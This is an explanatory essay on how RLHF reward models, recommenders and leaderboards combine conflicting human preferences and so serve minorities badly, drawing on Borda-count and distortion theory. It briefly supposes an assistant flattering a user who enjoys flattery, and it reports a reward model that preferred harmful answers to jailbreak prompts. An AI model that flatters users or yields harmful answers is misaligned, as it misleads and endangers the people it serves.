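# Whether AI systems optimised for an average user serve individuals and subgroups badly

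## What it means to build for an average user

Recommender systems, chat assistants and the public leaderboards that rank those assistants are all built from data that many people produce, such as star ratings, clicks and choices between two answers. Their designers usually treat the data as if they came from one imaginary person, the average user, whose preferences best fit the pooled data. This works well for everyone when people want much the same thing, but when they differ, some people get an output that serves them worse than another the system could have given them. This is an aggregation failure.

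Judging whether a system serves some people worse than others requires a measure. Utility is a number for how good an output is for a given person. A table of drug doses might have a utility of 9 for a nurse and 1 for a child with a school project. Such differences matter only if they are real and lasting. Researchers use "preference heterogeneity" for real differences in what people prefer and "noise" for differences caused by misclicks or hurried answers. A subgroup is a set of users who share a trait, such as age, language or taste, that is associated with some of these differences.

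### How a system comes to have an average user

A recommender predicts how much each user will like each item and shows the items with the highest predictions. A classic way to train one is to minimise mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings across the logs. Suppose nine viewers gave a film five stars, a tenth gave it one, and the model has no other information about them. The prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the mean, 4.6 stars, which is off by 0.4 for the nine and by 3.6 for the tenth.

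Many real recommenders describe each user by a short list of numbers learned from that user's history, so the tenth viewer can get a different prediction from the rest. But training still minimises the average error across everyone's ratings, and a model of limited size lowers that average fastest by fitting tastes that many people share. A related symptom is popularity bias, a tendency to show popular items more than users' own histories warrant.

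Chat assistants reach the same result through a longer process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the usual steps. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, and train it further on good answers that people wrote. Annotators then make pairwise comparisons, picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer. For a question about boiling an egg, it might score a clear recipe 1.7 and a rambling one 0.4. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

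Annotators supply choices and the reward model needs scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one output wins:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the gap of 1.3 between the egg recipes gives 79%. Training searches for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them, as Liu and colleagues point out. The scores therefore rank two answers without showing whether either is good.

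The classical version of the formula models an average user because all annotators share one reward function, r. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) contrasts this with a version of the same formula that has a separate r for each type of person. A shared r can't distinguish between two explanations for a split vote. If 60% of the choices favour answer A, every annotator might pick A six times in ten, or 60% of the annotators might always pick A and the other 40% never pick it. The fitted difference in r between the two answers is 0.41 in both cases.

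Gârbacea (2026) writes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a reward model trained on pooled data cannot tell unanimous agreement from an even split. That is too strong under Bradley–Terry, because unanimity produces a large gap in scores and an even split produces none. But the scores don't distinguish a crowd of indifferent people from one split evenly between firm and opposite views, which are very different situations for anyone designing a single assistant.

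A chat assistant also has the prompt to work from. A user who asks for two sentences will generally get two. Where the prompt doesn't specify something, the assistant falls back on what would suit an average user. For a short question, that covers nearly everything, including length, tone, how much the reader already knows, and how many warnings to attach.

Leaderboards of the arena type put the Bradley–Terry formula to another use. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The operators fit one score per model to everybody's votes and publish the ranking. Imagine that programmers cast 70% of the votes between models A and B and choose A 60% of the time, while people who want help with letters cast the remaining 30% and choose B 60% of the time. A takes 54% of the merged vote and ranks higher. A letter writer who trusts the ranking picks the model that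 letter writers like less. (When all models meet equally often, the order matches a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.)

### Ten measurements of an airman

The idea of the average person is much older than AI systems. In 1831, the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet described the average man as "a fictitious being" (translation from *Adolphe Quetelet as Statistician*). He later came to treat this figure as a real type and even an ideal, according to Jahoda's *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* (2015).

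The best-known search for such a person took place in the US Air Force. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, selected ten body measurements useful in designing clothes from a 1950 survey of 4,063 flying personnel. A man counted as average on a measurement if he came within about three tenths of a standard deviation of the mean. (The standard deviation measures spread; for height it was 6.2 cm.) This band was fairly generous, since on most measurements it included about 25% to 30% of the men and was at least as wide as a full clothing size. Daniels applied the ten bands one after another, each time dropping the men who fell outside.

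| Measurement | Average on this one, of all 4,063 | Men left after this step | Share of the previous step's men who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 (26%) | 1,055 | 26% |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 (25%) | 302 | 29% |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 (31%) | 143 | 47% |
| Crotch height | 1,105 (27%) | 73 | 51% |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 (27%) | 28 | 38% |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 (27%) | 12 | 43% |
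| Neck circumference | 1,713 (42%) | 6 | 50% |
| Waist circumference | 990 (24%) | 3 | 50% |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 (27%) | 2 | 67% |
| Crotch length | 1,008 (25%) | 0 | 0% |

Nobody was average on all ten dimensions. Daniels concluded that the average man is "a misleading and illusory concept as a basis for design criteria", especially when a design involves more than one dimension.

Much of this result follows from arithmetic. If 30% of people are near average on each of ten independent traits, the share near average on all ten is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. The expected number in a sample of 4,063 men is about 0.02, so finding none is unsurprising.

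Real traits are correlated, which raises the share of people who are average on all of them. Of all the airmen, 31% had average sleeves; of those already average in height and chest, 47% did. If the measurements had been independent, the percentages in the table would have left about 0.05 men after nine steps, but Daniels still had two. *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise on newer data with slightly wider bands and found that 3 of 6,068 US military personnel, and none of 2,391 civilians, were average on all ten measurements. The military figure is roughly 490 per million, about eighty times the figure for independent traits but still tiny. All three were men. The military sample was about two thirds male, so the pooled means were closer to men's measurements than to women's,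 and no woman remained after the sixth measurement.

Popular accounts link Daniels's study to aircraft cockpits and a run of crashes, and Pettys-Baker and colleagues retell that story from a 2015 book by Todd Rose. Daniels does not mention crashes in his 1952 note, and he mentions cockpits only once, to remark that measurements relevant to them would have given much the same result.

Daniels also gave an example in which a single design serves most men well once the designer stops aiming for the average. A doorway exactly as high as the average man forces about half of all men to stoop. One built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% walk through upright, and shorter men lose nothing.

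Some qualities of an AI system's answers benefit nearly every user. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from several language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and the other answers Cyril Ramaphosa, adding a reminder that positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The user prefers the second answer. Practically everyone wants the right name, so pooled data are an excellent guide here. The reminder is a matter of taste, since some readers value it and others find it clutter. Because the user chose between whole answers, the choice doesn't show how much the name and the reminder each contributed to it.

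### Three ways an average can misfit

The average of users' preferences can match no actual user's preference. Gârbacea draws users as separate clusters, with the pooled reward in the empty space between them. A recommender that minimises squared error can produce this result directly, because if half of users rate an item one and half rate it five, the mean is three. Pairwise comparisons can also favour an answer that few people want most. Suppose 50 people rank a one-line answer first, half a page second and three pages last, and 50 others rank them in the opposite order. Every pairing ends 50–50, so all three answers get the same score. If ten more people join whose favourite is half a page, it beats each alternative by 60 to 50 and becomes the top answer, though 100 of the 110 people would prefer a different one. How bad that is depends on how much they mind. Half a page may be the best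 single answer available if everyone finds it tolerable, but it fails nearly everybody if half the readers needed the detail and the other half gave up after a sentence.

When a majority outvotes a minority, by contrast, the average user closely resembles many real people. In Gârbacea's example, 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. The model becomes direct, which satisfies only the 60%. Training can also favour the majority more heavily than the vote did. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the odds of a direct answer equal the starting odds multiplied by e^(score gap / drift penalty weight). The score gap for a 60–40 split is 0.41. If the starting model uses both styles equally often, a penalty weight of 1 makes 60% of answers direct, in line with the vote, while a weight of 0.1 makes 98% direct.

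Gârbacea writes that averaged training produces "responses that partially satisfy everyone while fully satisfying no one". That describes the half-page answer fairly well, but not the 60–40 case, in which the majority is fully satisfied and only the minority is badly served. The difference matters in practice because a survey of the 60–40 case could show high mean satisfaction even though two users in five were badly served.

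Daniels's airmen show the remaining kind of misfit, in which each of the average man's traits is common but no one person has them all. An assistant's answers also vary on many dimensions, and Gârbacea raises the case of a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style together. Suppose there are ten independent choices of style, with a 60% majority on each. An answer that follows every majority matches only 0.6% of users on all ten. It still matches the typical user on six, and whether that is enough depends on how much each mismatch matters. A flight suit that is too tight at the chest is useless even if the sleeves fit, but an explanation that is a little too formal may still be useful. The body measurements show that the average combination is rare, but they don't show how much users lose when an assistant is built for it.

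### Sampling, and what people want

All three misfits can occur with a flawless sample. Gârbacea also objects that preference data comes mostly from English-speaking, Western, educated people, and that a few thousand of them shape models for billions of users. That is sampling bias, which is separate from aggregation, the problem of how to combine the answers once the right people have given them. Daniels drew on the population that was going to wear the clothes, and a better sample would not have contained an average airman.

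The two problems also call for different repairs. If 60% of users want caveats but 60% of annotators want directness, recruiting a representative panel, or giving more weight to under-represented groups, would make the assistant add caveats. That would be better for more users, but the 40% who want directness would lose out. Improving on that requires a different rule for combining the answers, or personalisation, which gives people different outputs based on what the system knows about them. Neither problem would arise if everyone agreed, because a skewed sample would then give the same answers as a representative one.

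Ratings, clicks and votes record what people preferred at the time, which is not always what is good for them. A student may prefer the finished solution to a hint that would have taught more, and a patient may prefer reassurance to advice to see a doctor today. Utility can mean either preference or benefit, and studies differ in which they measure. A leaderboard counts preferences, while a clinician who judges whether advice is safe for a particular patient is assessing benefit. An assistant fitted perfectly to one person's preferences would have no aggregation failure as measured by preference, but it could still harm that person, for instance by flattering someone who enjoys flattery.

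## Theory of what one model learns from people who disagree

When annotators want different things, fitting a reward model combines their preferences into one ranking, usually by a rule nobody chose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the standard procedure follows the Borda count, which can rank outputs differently from average utility.

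### Hidden context and the Borda theorem

Hidden context is any information that affects people's choices but that the reward model doesn't receive. The obvious example is the annotator's identity, since developers usually merge everyone's choices anonymously. Other examples are the instructions an annotator followed and a momentary lapse of attention. If z stands for everything hidden, a person's utility for an output a is u(a, z), but the model's score r(a) can depend only on a.

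For two outputs a and b, p(a, b) is the share of their comparisons that a wins, across all annotators. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over all other outputs b. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry fitting scores a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any output any score.

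Training stops when no small change to any score would improve the fit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this happens when each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number (leaving aside a small penalty on large scores). An output's predicted wins rise with its score, so the output with more actual wins must have the higher score. The proof holds even if the annotators disagree or don't choose in the way the formula assumes.

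Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins only 40% of its comparisons with A but all of those with C, so it averages 70% and gets the top score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey, describes the rule as favouring "breadth of acceptability rather than depth of support".

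The ranking can also change with the options that are compared. In the example, A would have come first if the developers had never included C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using utilities estimated from the answers. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136. More data would not help, because the ranking depends on the mix of comparisons, not their number.

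Annotators can exploit the rule too. If the 60% who want A falsely put B last, B's average drops to 40% and A wins.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), however, cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities, and so would put A first, if a single evaluator labels each comparison. How closely a real dataset follows the Borda pattern therefore depends on how its developers collected it. Following majorities does not necessarily maximise average utility either.

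### How strong preferences lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined assistant for college applicants. Its developers ask customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

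Suppose that for 80% of students other content is worth 0.1 and grant information 0, while for the remaining 20% grant information is worth 1 and other content 0. Grant information has the higher average utility, 0.2 compared with 0.08. But if everyone always picks what they prefer, other content wins 80% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, because each choice counts equally whether the student has 0.1 or 1 at stake.

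Real annotators make errors, and these are surprisingly helpful. People are more likely to pick the "wrong" option when they barely care, so inconsistent choices give information about how strong their preferences are. If the students choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with each difference in utility multiplied by a steepness k, a large k means that even a small difference settles the choice.

| Steepness k | Majority picks other content | Minority picks other content | Other content's pooled share |
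|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 79% |
| 10 | 73% | 0% | 58% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 50% |
| 2 | 55% | 12% | 46% |

At steepness 5 the result is almost a tie (49.9%), and at 2 the grant information wins, because the majority, whose preference is weak, splits its votes while the minority still nearly always votes for it. When all the differences are small relative to the noise, the pooled share moves roughly in line with the difference in average utility, so pooled training gets close to the right answer.

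This solution is limited because it assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy for a given difference in utility. A careless annotator with a strong preference can make the same choices as a careful one with a weak preference.

There is also a limit to how much a strong preference can affect comparisons, because nobody can pick an option more than 100% of the time. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of users gain 1 from an option and 30% lose M. At steepness 1, the option wins at least 51% of comparisons, however large M is and however much users lose on average.

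Aouad and colleagues also describe this bias as a reweighting of people. Under some simplifying assumptions about the data, the fitted reward is a weighted average of individual utilities, with each person's weight equal to the variance of their choices. The variance is 0.25 for someone who picks either option half the time and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same one 99% of the time. They conclude that, in the limit, training ignores the people who care most. That goes a bit too far, since the weight shrinks only about as fast as the preference grows. The product of the two levels off, so people with very strong preferences still influence the fitted reward.

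Whether the ceiling is a defect depends partly on how much strong preferences should count. It hurts the low-income applicants, but it also stops a few people with extreme demands from dictating the output for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise this danger themselves.

They also prove that the Borda ranking matches average utility when the differences between people behave like random noise that is independent across outputs and has the same distribution for each one. Slight differences in taste for wording might come close to meeting this condition. The Pell Grant case violates it badly, because people differ ten times as much over the grant information as over the other content.

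Without some such condition, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. An error-free 80–20 split looks the same whether the minority has 1 at stake or 0.01, and the right answer differs. (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility this can cost.)

### When does pooling produce a bland compromise?

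*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links the complaint that models give middling answers nobody wants to the Borda count. It suggests that models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the statistics of their training.

The simplest case doesn't support the claim that optimising for an average user serves subgroups badly. Suppose two equal groups have opposite favourites, each worth 1 to its own group and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.6 to everybody. If choices follow a logistic curve with a steepness of 5, the compromise beats the first group's favourite in 12% of that group's choices and 95% of the other group's, or about 54% overall. A compromise worth 0.4 gets about 46% and loses.

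At any finite steepness, the break-even point is 0.5, which is also the average utility of each favourite. So pooled training promotes the compromise exactly when it is better on average. When the compromise is worth less than 0.5, the two favourites tie for the top score. The assistant may then give each about half the time, whoever is asking, which is a real failure even though the output isn't bland.

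The complaint becomes correct when the groups are less symmetrical. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups who want summaries of different lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. People who want long summaries vote for medium over short, people who want short summaries vote for medium over long, and people who mildly prefer medium vote for it in both comparisons.

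The size of this bias again depends on how noisy people's choices are. At steepness 1, which Shirali and colleagues assume, medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons. If the starting model uses all three lengths equally and the drift penalty weight is 1, RLHF would make 34% of summaries medium, instead of the 26% implied by the true average utilities. With error-free choices, medium summaries win two thirds of their comparisons, and the bias is much larger.

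They found a similar pattern in a Pew question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). They divided respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. C ranked first by Borda count, although it was only the second or third preference of each group, while D ranked first by average utility. This is suggestive, but the utilities come from a model of how people answer surveys, and no one was actually bound by a single answer chosen for everyone.

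### Majorities on separate features

An answer also combines many features, and choosing each feature by majority can produce an answer that no user wants. Suppose an answer can include an example, a caveat and a source. One user wants only the example and the caveat, another wants only the example and the source, and a third wants only the caveat and the source. Each feature has the support of two users out of three, so following the majority on each gives an answer with all three features, which none of the users wants.

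Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, studied this problem in voting. They found that none of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles county had voted for the winning side on all 28 state propositions in 1990. Like the absence of an average airman, this is not very surprising, given the 268 million possible combinations. A set of three environmental bond issues on the same ballot is more informative. The winning combination was yes, no, yes, which fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% had voted yes on all three and 25% had voted no on all three.

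Brams and colleagues point out that an outcome can be good even if it is nobody's first choice. If each user's utility is the number of features that match their wishes, (1,1,1) scores 2 with everyone, while each user's favourite averages only 1.67 across the three users. The combination nobody chose is therefore the best single answer. They show that, in general, taking the majority on each feature maximises the total number of matches. But if an answer is useless unless every feature is right, (1,1,1) is worth nothing to anyone.

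A flexible reward model would not pick (1,1,1) in that case, because annotators normally compare whole answers and the model would learn that (1,1,1) loses. Against (1,1,0), for example, one user votes for (1,1,0) and the other two choose at random, so (1,1,1) wins only a third of the time.

A linear reward model scores each feature separately and adds up the scores, so it cannot represent features that are valuable only in certain combinations. If annotators compare all eight combinations equally often, each feature gets a positive score because it appears in two of the three favourites, and (1,1,1) gets the highest total. Developers who add up separate ratings for each quality run the same risk.

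Modern reward models are large neural networks that take the whole answer as input, so they can in principle learn about combinations. They probably behave more like the linear model when there are few comparisons of a particular combination, though this is a guess about how they generalise.

Linear reward models have other problems when people disagree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Bradley–Terry-style reward learning can fail natural axioms for combining rankings, such as the axiom that an output everybody prefers to another should score higher. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) shows that adding a free term for each output lets a linear reward respect every unanimous preference. This only fixes the scores of outputs in the data, because a term fitted to one output doesn't help score a new one.

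### Why pooled comparisons cannot reveal the groups

It is not always possible to find the groups in the data and treat them separately. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose half of all annotators have some set of tastes and the other half have exactly the opposite. If someone in one half picks answer A with probability p, someone in the other half picks it with probability 1 − p. The pooled share is then 50% for every pair, whatever the tastes are, so a population divided over the length of answers produces the same data as one divided over politeness.

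A 2026 position paper, *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, simulates two subgroups with opposing preferences over five attributes. The pooled model had a mean squared error of 0.008 for the whole population and 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups, about eight times as much. These are probably errors in predicted choice probabilities, in which case the typical error was about 9 percentage points for the population and 25 for a subgroup. In separate runs, the ratio of subgroup error to population error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups grew more different.

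These figures show that a model can fit pooled data well overall and still predict badly for everyone in the data. The identifiability problem is that developers can't tell from pooled data that anything needs fixing. The figures don't measure that problem, because one shared score would fit two opposed groups badly even if the developers knew who belonged to each group.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three possible causes of an even split: noise, a lasting division, and people who consider the answers tied but have to pick one. Which of these is behind a given split remains unknown, and this matters because noise calls for more averaging, a lasting division for personalisation, and a tie perhaps for a further question to the user.

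Slightly richer data can separate the cases. One method is to ask some annotators the same question twice. On an evenly split question, two different annotators disagree half the time. If the split is lasting, each annotator gives the same answer both times, but if it is noise, an annotator's two answers also differ half the time. A "no preference" button then separates noise from ties. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, a rule that had to choose between the three actions did little better than chance with pooled choices alone, and became reliable only with both the repeated questions and the button.

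Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking each person to pick the best of three answers. Suppose half the annotators like length and half dislike it, with equal strength. Short, medium and long answers then all tie in pairwise comparisons. But when offered all three at once, the annotators mostly choose short or long. If their tastes are moderately strong (a utility gap of 2 between neighbouring lengths, at steepness 1), short and long each get 44% of the choices and medium gets 12%. Indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. If the reward model is linear and the variety of answers meets some conditions, one such choice from each of an unlimited number of people is enough to identify the distribution of tastes.

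### Repairs and their costs

Siththaranjan and colleagues use ordinary pairwise data but change what the model produces. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible utilities for each output instead of a single score. One version fits a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of values. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters for that output.

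They tested it on a public dataset in which half the comparisons reflected which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful. The models were trained without labels showing which was which. r² estimates the share of variation in utility that comes from the outputs themselves rather than from hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, it was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. So the method detected that something was missing, but it can't identify what, and a wide range of estimated utilities could come from noise as well as from lasting disagreement.

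The ranges can also guide the choice of output. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer at the 1st percentile of its range, which penalises answers that might be very bad by some standard. They tested this cautious scoring on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the jailbreaks. With cautious scoring, that fell to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

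Such caution works better for avoiding harmful answers than for serving minorities. In the Pell Grant example, the utility of the grant information varies far more than that of other content. A model that fitted a mean and variance to these utilities and scored content by the 1st percentile would reject the grant information, even though its mean utility is higher.

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues targets average utility directly. Ordinary training fits a model to how often people choose each answer. The sign estimator aims only to rank the answer most people choose first, so a 55% majority and a 95% majority give the same target ranking. This works if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for everyone who values an output more than average by some amount, someone else values it less by the same amount. The majority's choice then also has the higher average utility.

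Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, based on real people's answers to about 500 questions each. A language model estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted utilities for each persona to these estimates and treated the average of those utilities as the truth. The ordinary method disagreed with the average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the estimator seems to tolerate some violation of it. It is also easy to adopt, since it changes only the training objective and needs no record of who made which choice.

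The ordinary method already got 88% of pairs right, though, and these were imitations of people whose preferences differed fairly little. The sign estimator also would not help the Pell Grant applicants at steepness 10, because it would follow the 58% majority. Its assumption rules out lopsided disagreement, such as when a small minority has a lot at stake.

Other methods collect more information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose. It models each choice as a build-up of evidence, which is faster when the difference in utility is larger, so a quick answer suggests a strong preference. Response times therefore supply some of the missing information about intensity, if they reflect preference and not, say, reading speed.

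Shirali and colleagues asked what developers could achieve if they knew each annotator's type. They studied direct alignment, which trains the language model on the comparisons without building a separate reward model. Even knowing only that two choices came from the same person allows an approximate correction towards average utility. If every type of user judges every pair, a training objective can recover exactly the policy that maximises average utility, given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

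Discarding disagreements can help a minority with strong preferences. In the Pell Grant example at steepness 5, suppose each panel has four students from the majority and one from the minority. A panel can agree on other content only if the minority student makes a very unlikely choice. It can agree on the grant information if the four majority students, whose preferences are weak, all happen to choose it, which is much more likely. Unanimous panels therefore favour the grant information by about 20 to 1, which is the correct direction.

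Only about 2% of panels are unanimous, so the method discards nearly all of them. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types and Bradley–Terry choices, any objective of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard every pair with disagreement. If panel members chose without error, no panel would be unanimous.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized language model, with three simulated types who wanted long, short or medium-length text. Ordinary reward models matched the average preference on 89.6% of test pairs, and the new objective raised this to 93.9%. For direct alignment, it raised the figure from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get the training labels, the researchers repeatedly sampled the three types' choices on each pair until they agreed, which is easy in a simulation but would be expensive with people.

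Their more practical suggestion is to train a separate reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the averages to relabel the data. This uses all the comparisons, including the disagreements, but it takes more training and storage, and developers must know the types in advance or be able to infer them.

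## Theory of how much a single shared model costs its users

Pooled comparisons can rank outputs in the wrong order, and the damage ranges from trivial to severe. Gölz and colleagues measure it by dividing the highest average utility one shared model could deliver, if its developers knew everyone's utilities, by the average utility the trained model delivers. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can reach for any population of users, given unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means some population gets only half of it.

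In the analysis, utilities run from 0 to 1. Each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their own utilities, with the same steepness, β, for all users.

### The price of one comparison per user

Gölz and colleagues proved that no method that sees a single comparison from each user can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

When the steepness β is large, the bound is about β/2. In the paper's example, a user picks an output worth 1 over an output worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. This makes β the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, and the bound 2.34, so no method can guarantee every population more than about 43% of the best average.

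The loss comes from the curve in the choice formula. At steepness 4.6, a user who gains 0.01 from an output picks it 51.15% of the time, 1.15 percentage points above an even split. A user who gains 1 picks it 99% of the time, 49 points above. The gain is 100 times larger, but the margin is only 43 times larger. Small gains spread over many people therefore produce up to 2.34 times as many votes per unit of utility as large gains for a few. If the formula were linear, vote margins would be proportional to differences in average utility, and there would be no loss.

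Gölz and colleagues build their worst case from this imbalance. In it, 10.5% of users value one special output at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 89.5% value the special output at 0 and everything else at 0.05. When users compare the special output with any other, the minority picks it 99% of the time and the majority 44% of the time, so it wins about 50% of comparisons overall. Every other pair also splits evenly. The special output has an average utility of 0.105 and each of the others 0.045, but the data don't show which output is special. When there are many outputs, a method can only guess and will nearly always choose the wrong one.

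Several comparisons from the same person could reveal the minority, because its members would keep choosing the same output, but standard methods don't use this information. The bound still applies to any method, including RLHF, that avoids favouring an output that loses to every other output by majority vote.

### Nash learning from human feedback

One method achieves the bound exactly. Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score per output and works directly with win rates:

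1. The developers estimate from the comparisons how often each output beats each other output.
2. They set up a game between two players. Each player chooses a policy, meaning a probability for every possible output. A random user then compares one output from each policy, and the preferred output wins.
3. They search for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. One always exists, because the game is the same for both players.

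In the earlier example, where 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, RLHF chooses B. Nash learning chooses A, which beats each alternative by 60 to 40. Sometimes no answer beats all the others. If users split evenly among the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, every answer loses to another by two to one, and Nash learning gives each answer a third of the time.

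The proof of the guarantee starts from the fact that no permitted policy beats the Nash policy. The Nash policy therefore wins at least half the votes against the permitted policy with the highest average utility. At steepness 4.6, one policy can get at most 2.34 times as many votes per unit of utility as the other, so the Nash policy's average utility is at least 1/2.34 of the highest average.

RLHF ranks outputs by Borda count, which gives a weaker guarantee even if the model can move any distance from its starting point. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the Nash figure. It is always larger than the Nash figure when there are at least three outputs, and at high steepness it is at least about twice as large.

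| Steepness | Chance of picking an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without a drift limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

None of these figures depends on the number of outputs, which is a benefit of noisy choices. When voters never make errors, the unavoidable distortion grows with the number of options. Pairwise comparisons are also fairly good data to collect. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that under rules based mainly on people's top choices, distortion grows with the number of options or exponentially with steepness. The distortion of Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head majorities, stays within twice the Nash figure.

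### RLHF close to its starting point

Gölz and colleagues model the drift penalty used in real training as a cap on the KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Nash learning keeps its guarantee because the cap applies to both players. With the cap, however, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with steepness.

A version of the example at steepness 4.6 has three answers. A is mediocre, and B appeals only to a small minority. C is excellent for most people, but the starting model almost never produces it.

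| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Suppose C appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as A or B, perhaps because the developers took many answers from a stronger model. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how they do against C. B wins 4.9% of those comparisons and A wins 4.6%, so B gets the higher score. The cap lets the trained model produce C only rarely, but the model can still shift between A and B. RLHF shifts it to B, which has a fifth of A's average utility. Users who compared A and B directly would choose A 70% of the time, so Nash learning would favour A. At steepness 10, the same construction can reduce average utility by a factor of about 500.

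The result is worse if the developers' choices of pairs are correlated, for example because they often match particular outputs with each other. RLHF then has no finite bound at any steepness. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about arena leaderboards, which deliberately oversample new and highly ranked models.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which Haghtalab co-wrote, partly defends RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the outputs that people compared and the outputs that the starting model produces. The paper studies RLHF with clipped rewards, which keeps scores within a fixed range. For a representative range of drift penalties, it finds that distortion grows roughly as the steepness multiplied by the logarithm of the largest mismatch. If the largest mismatch rises from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1,000, its logarithm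 rises from 2.3 to 6.9, so the bound on distortion only triples.

They find that when people compare outputs drawn from the model's own starting distribution, the distortion of RLHF is at most a constant times the steepness, which is the best growth rate any method can have. This doesn't contradict the result of Gölz and colleagues, who allowed the compared outputs to come from anywhere and left this case open.

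The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes matched RLHF as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". This claim is stronger than the theorem, which shows that RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible *guarantee*. At steepness 4.6, even the best possible guarantee allows a loss of more than half.

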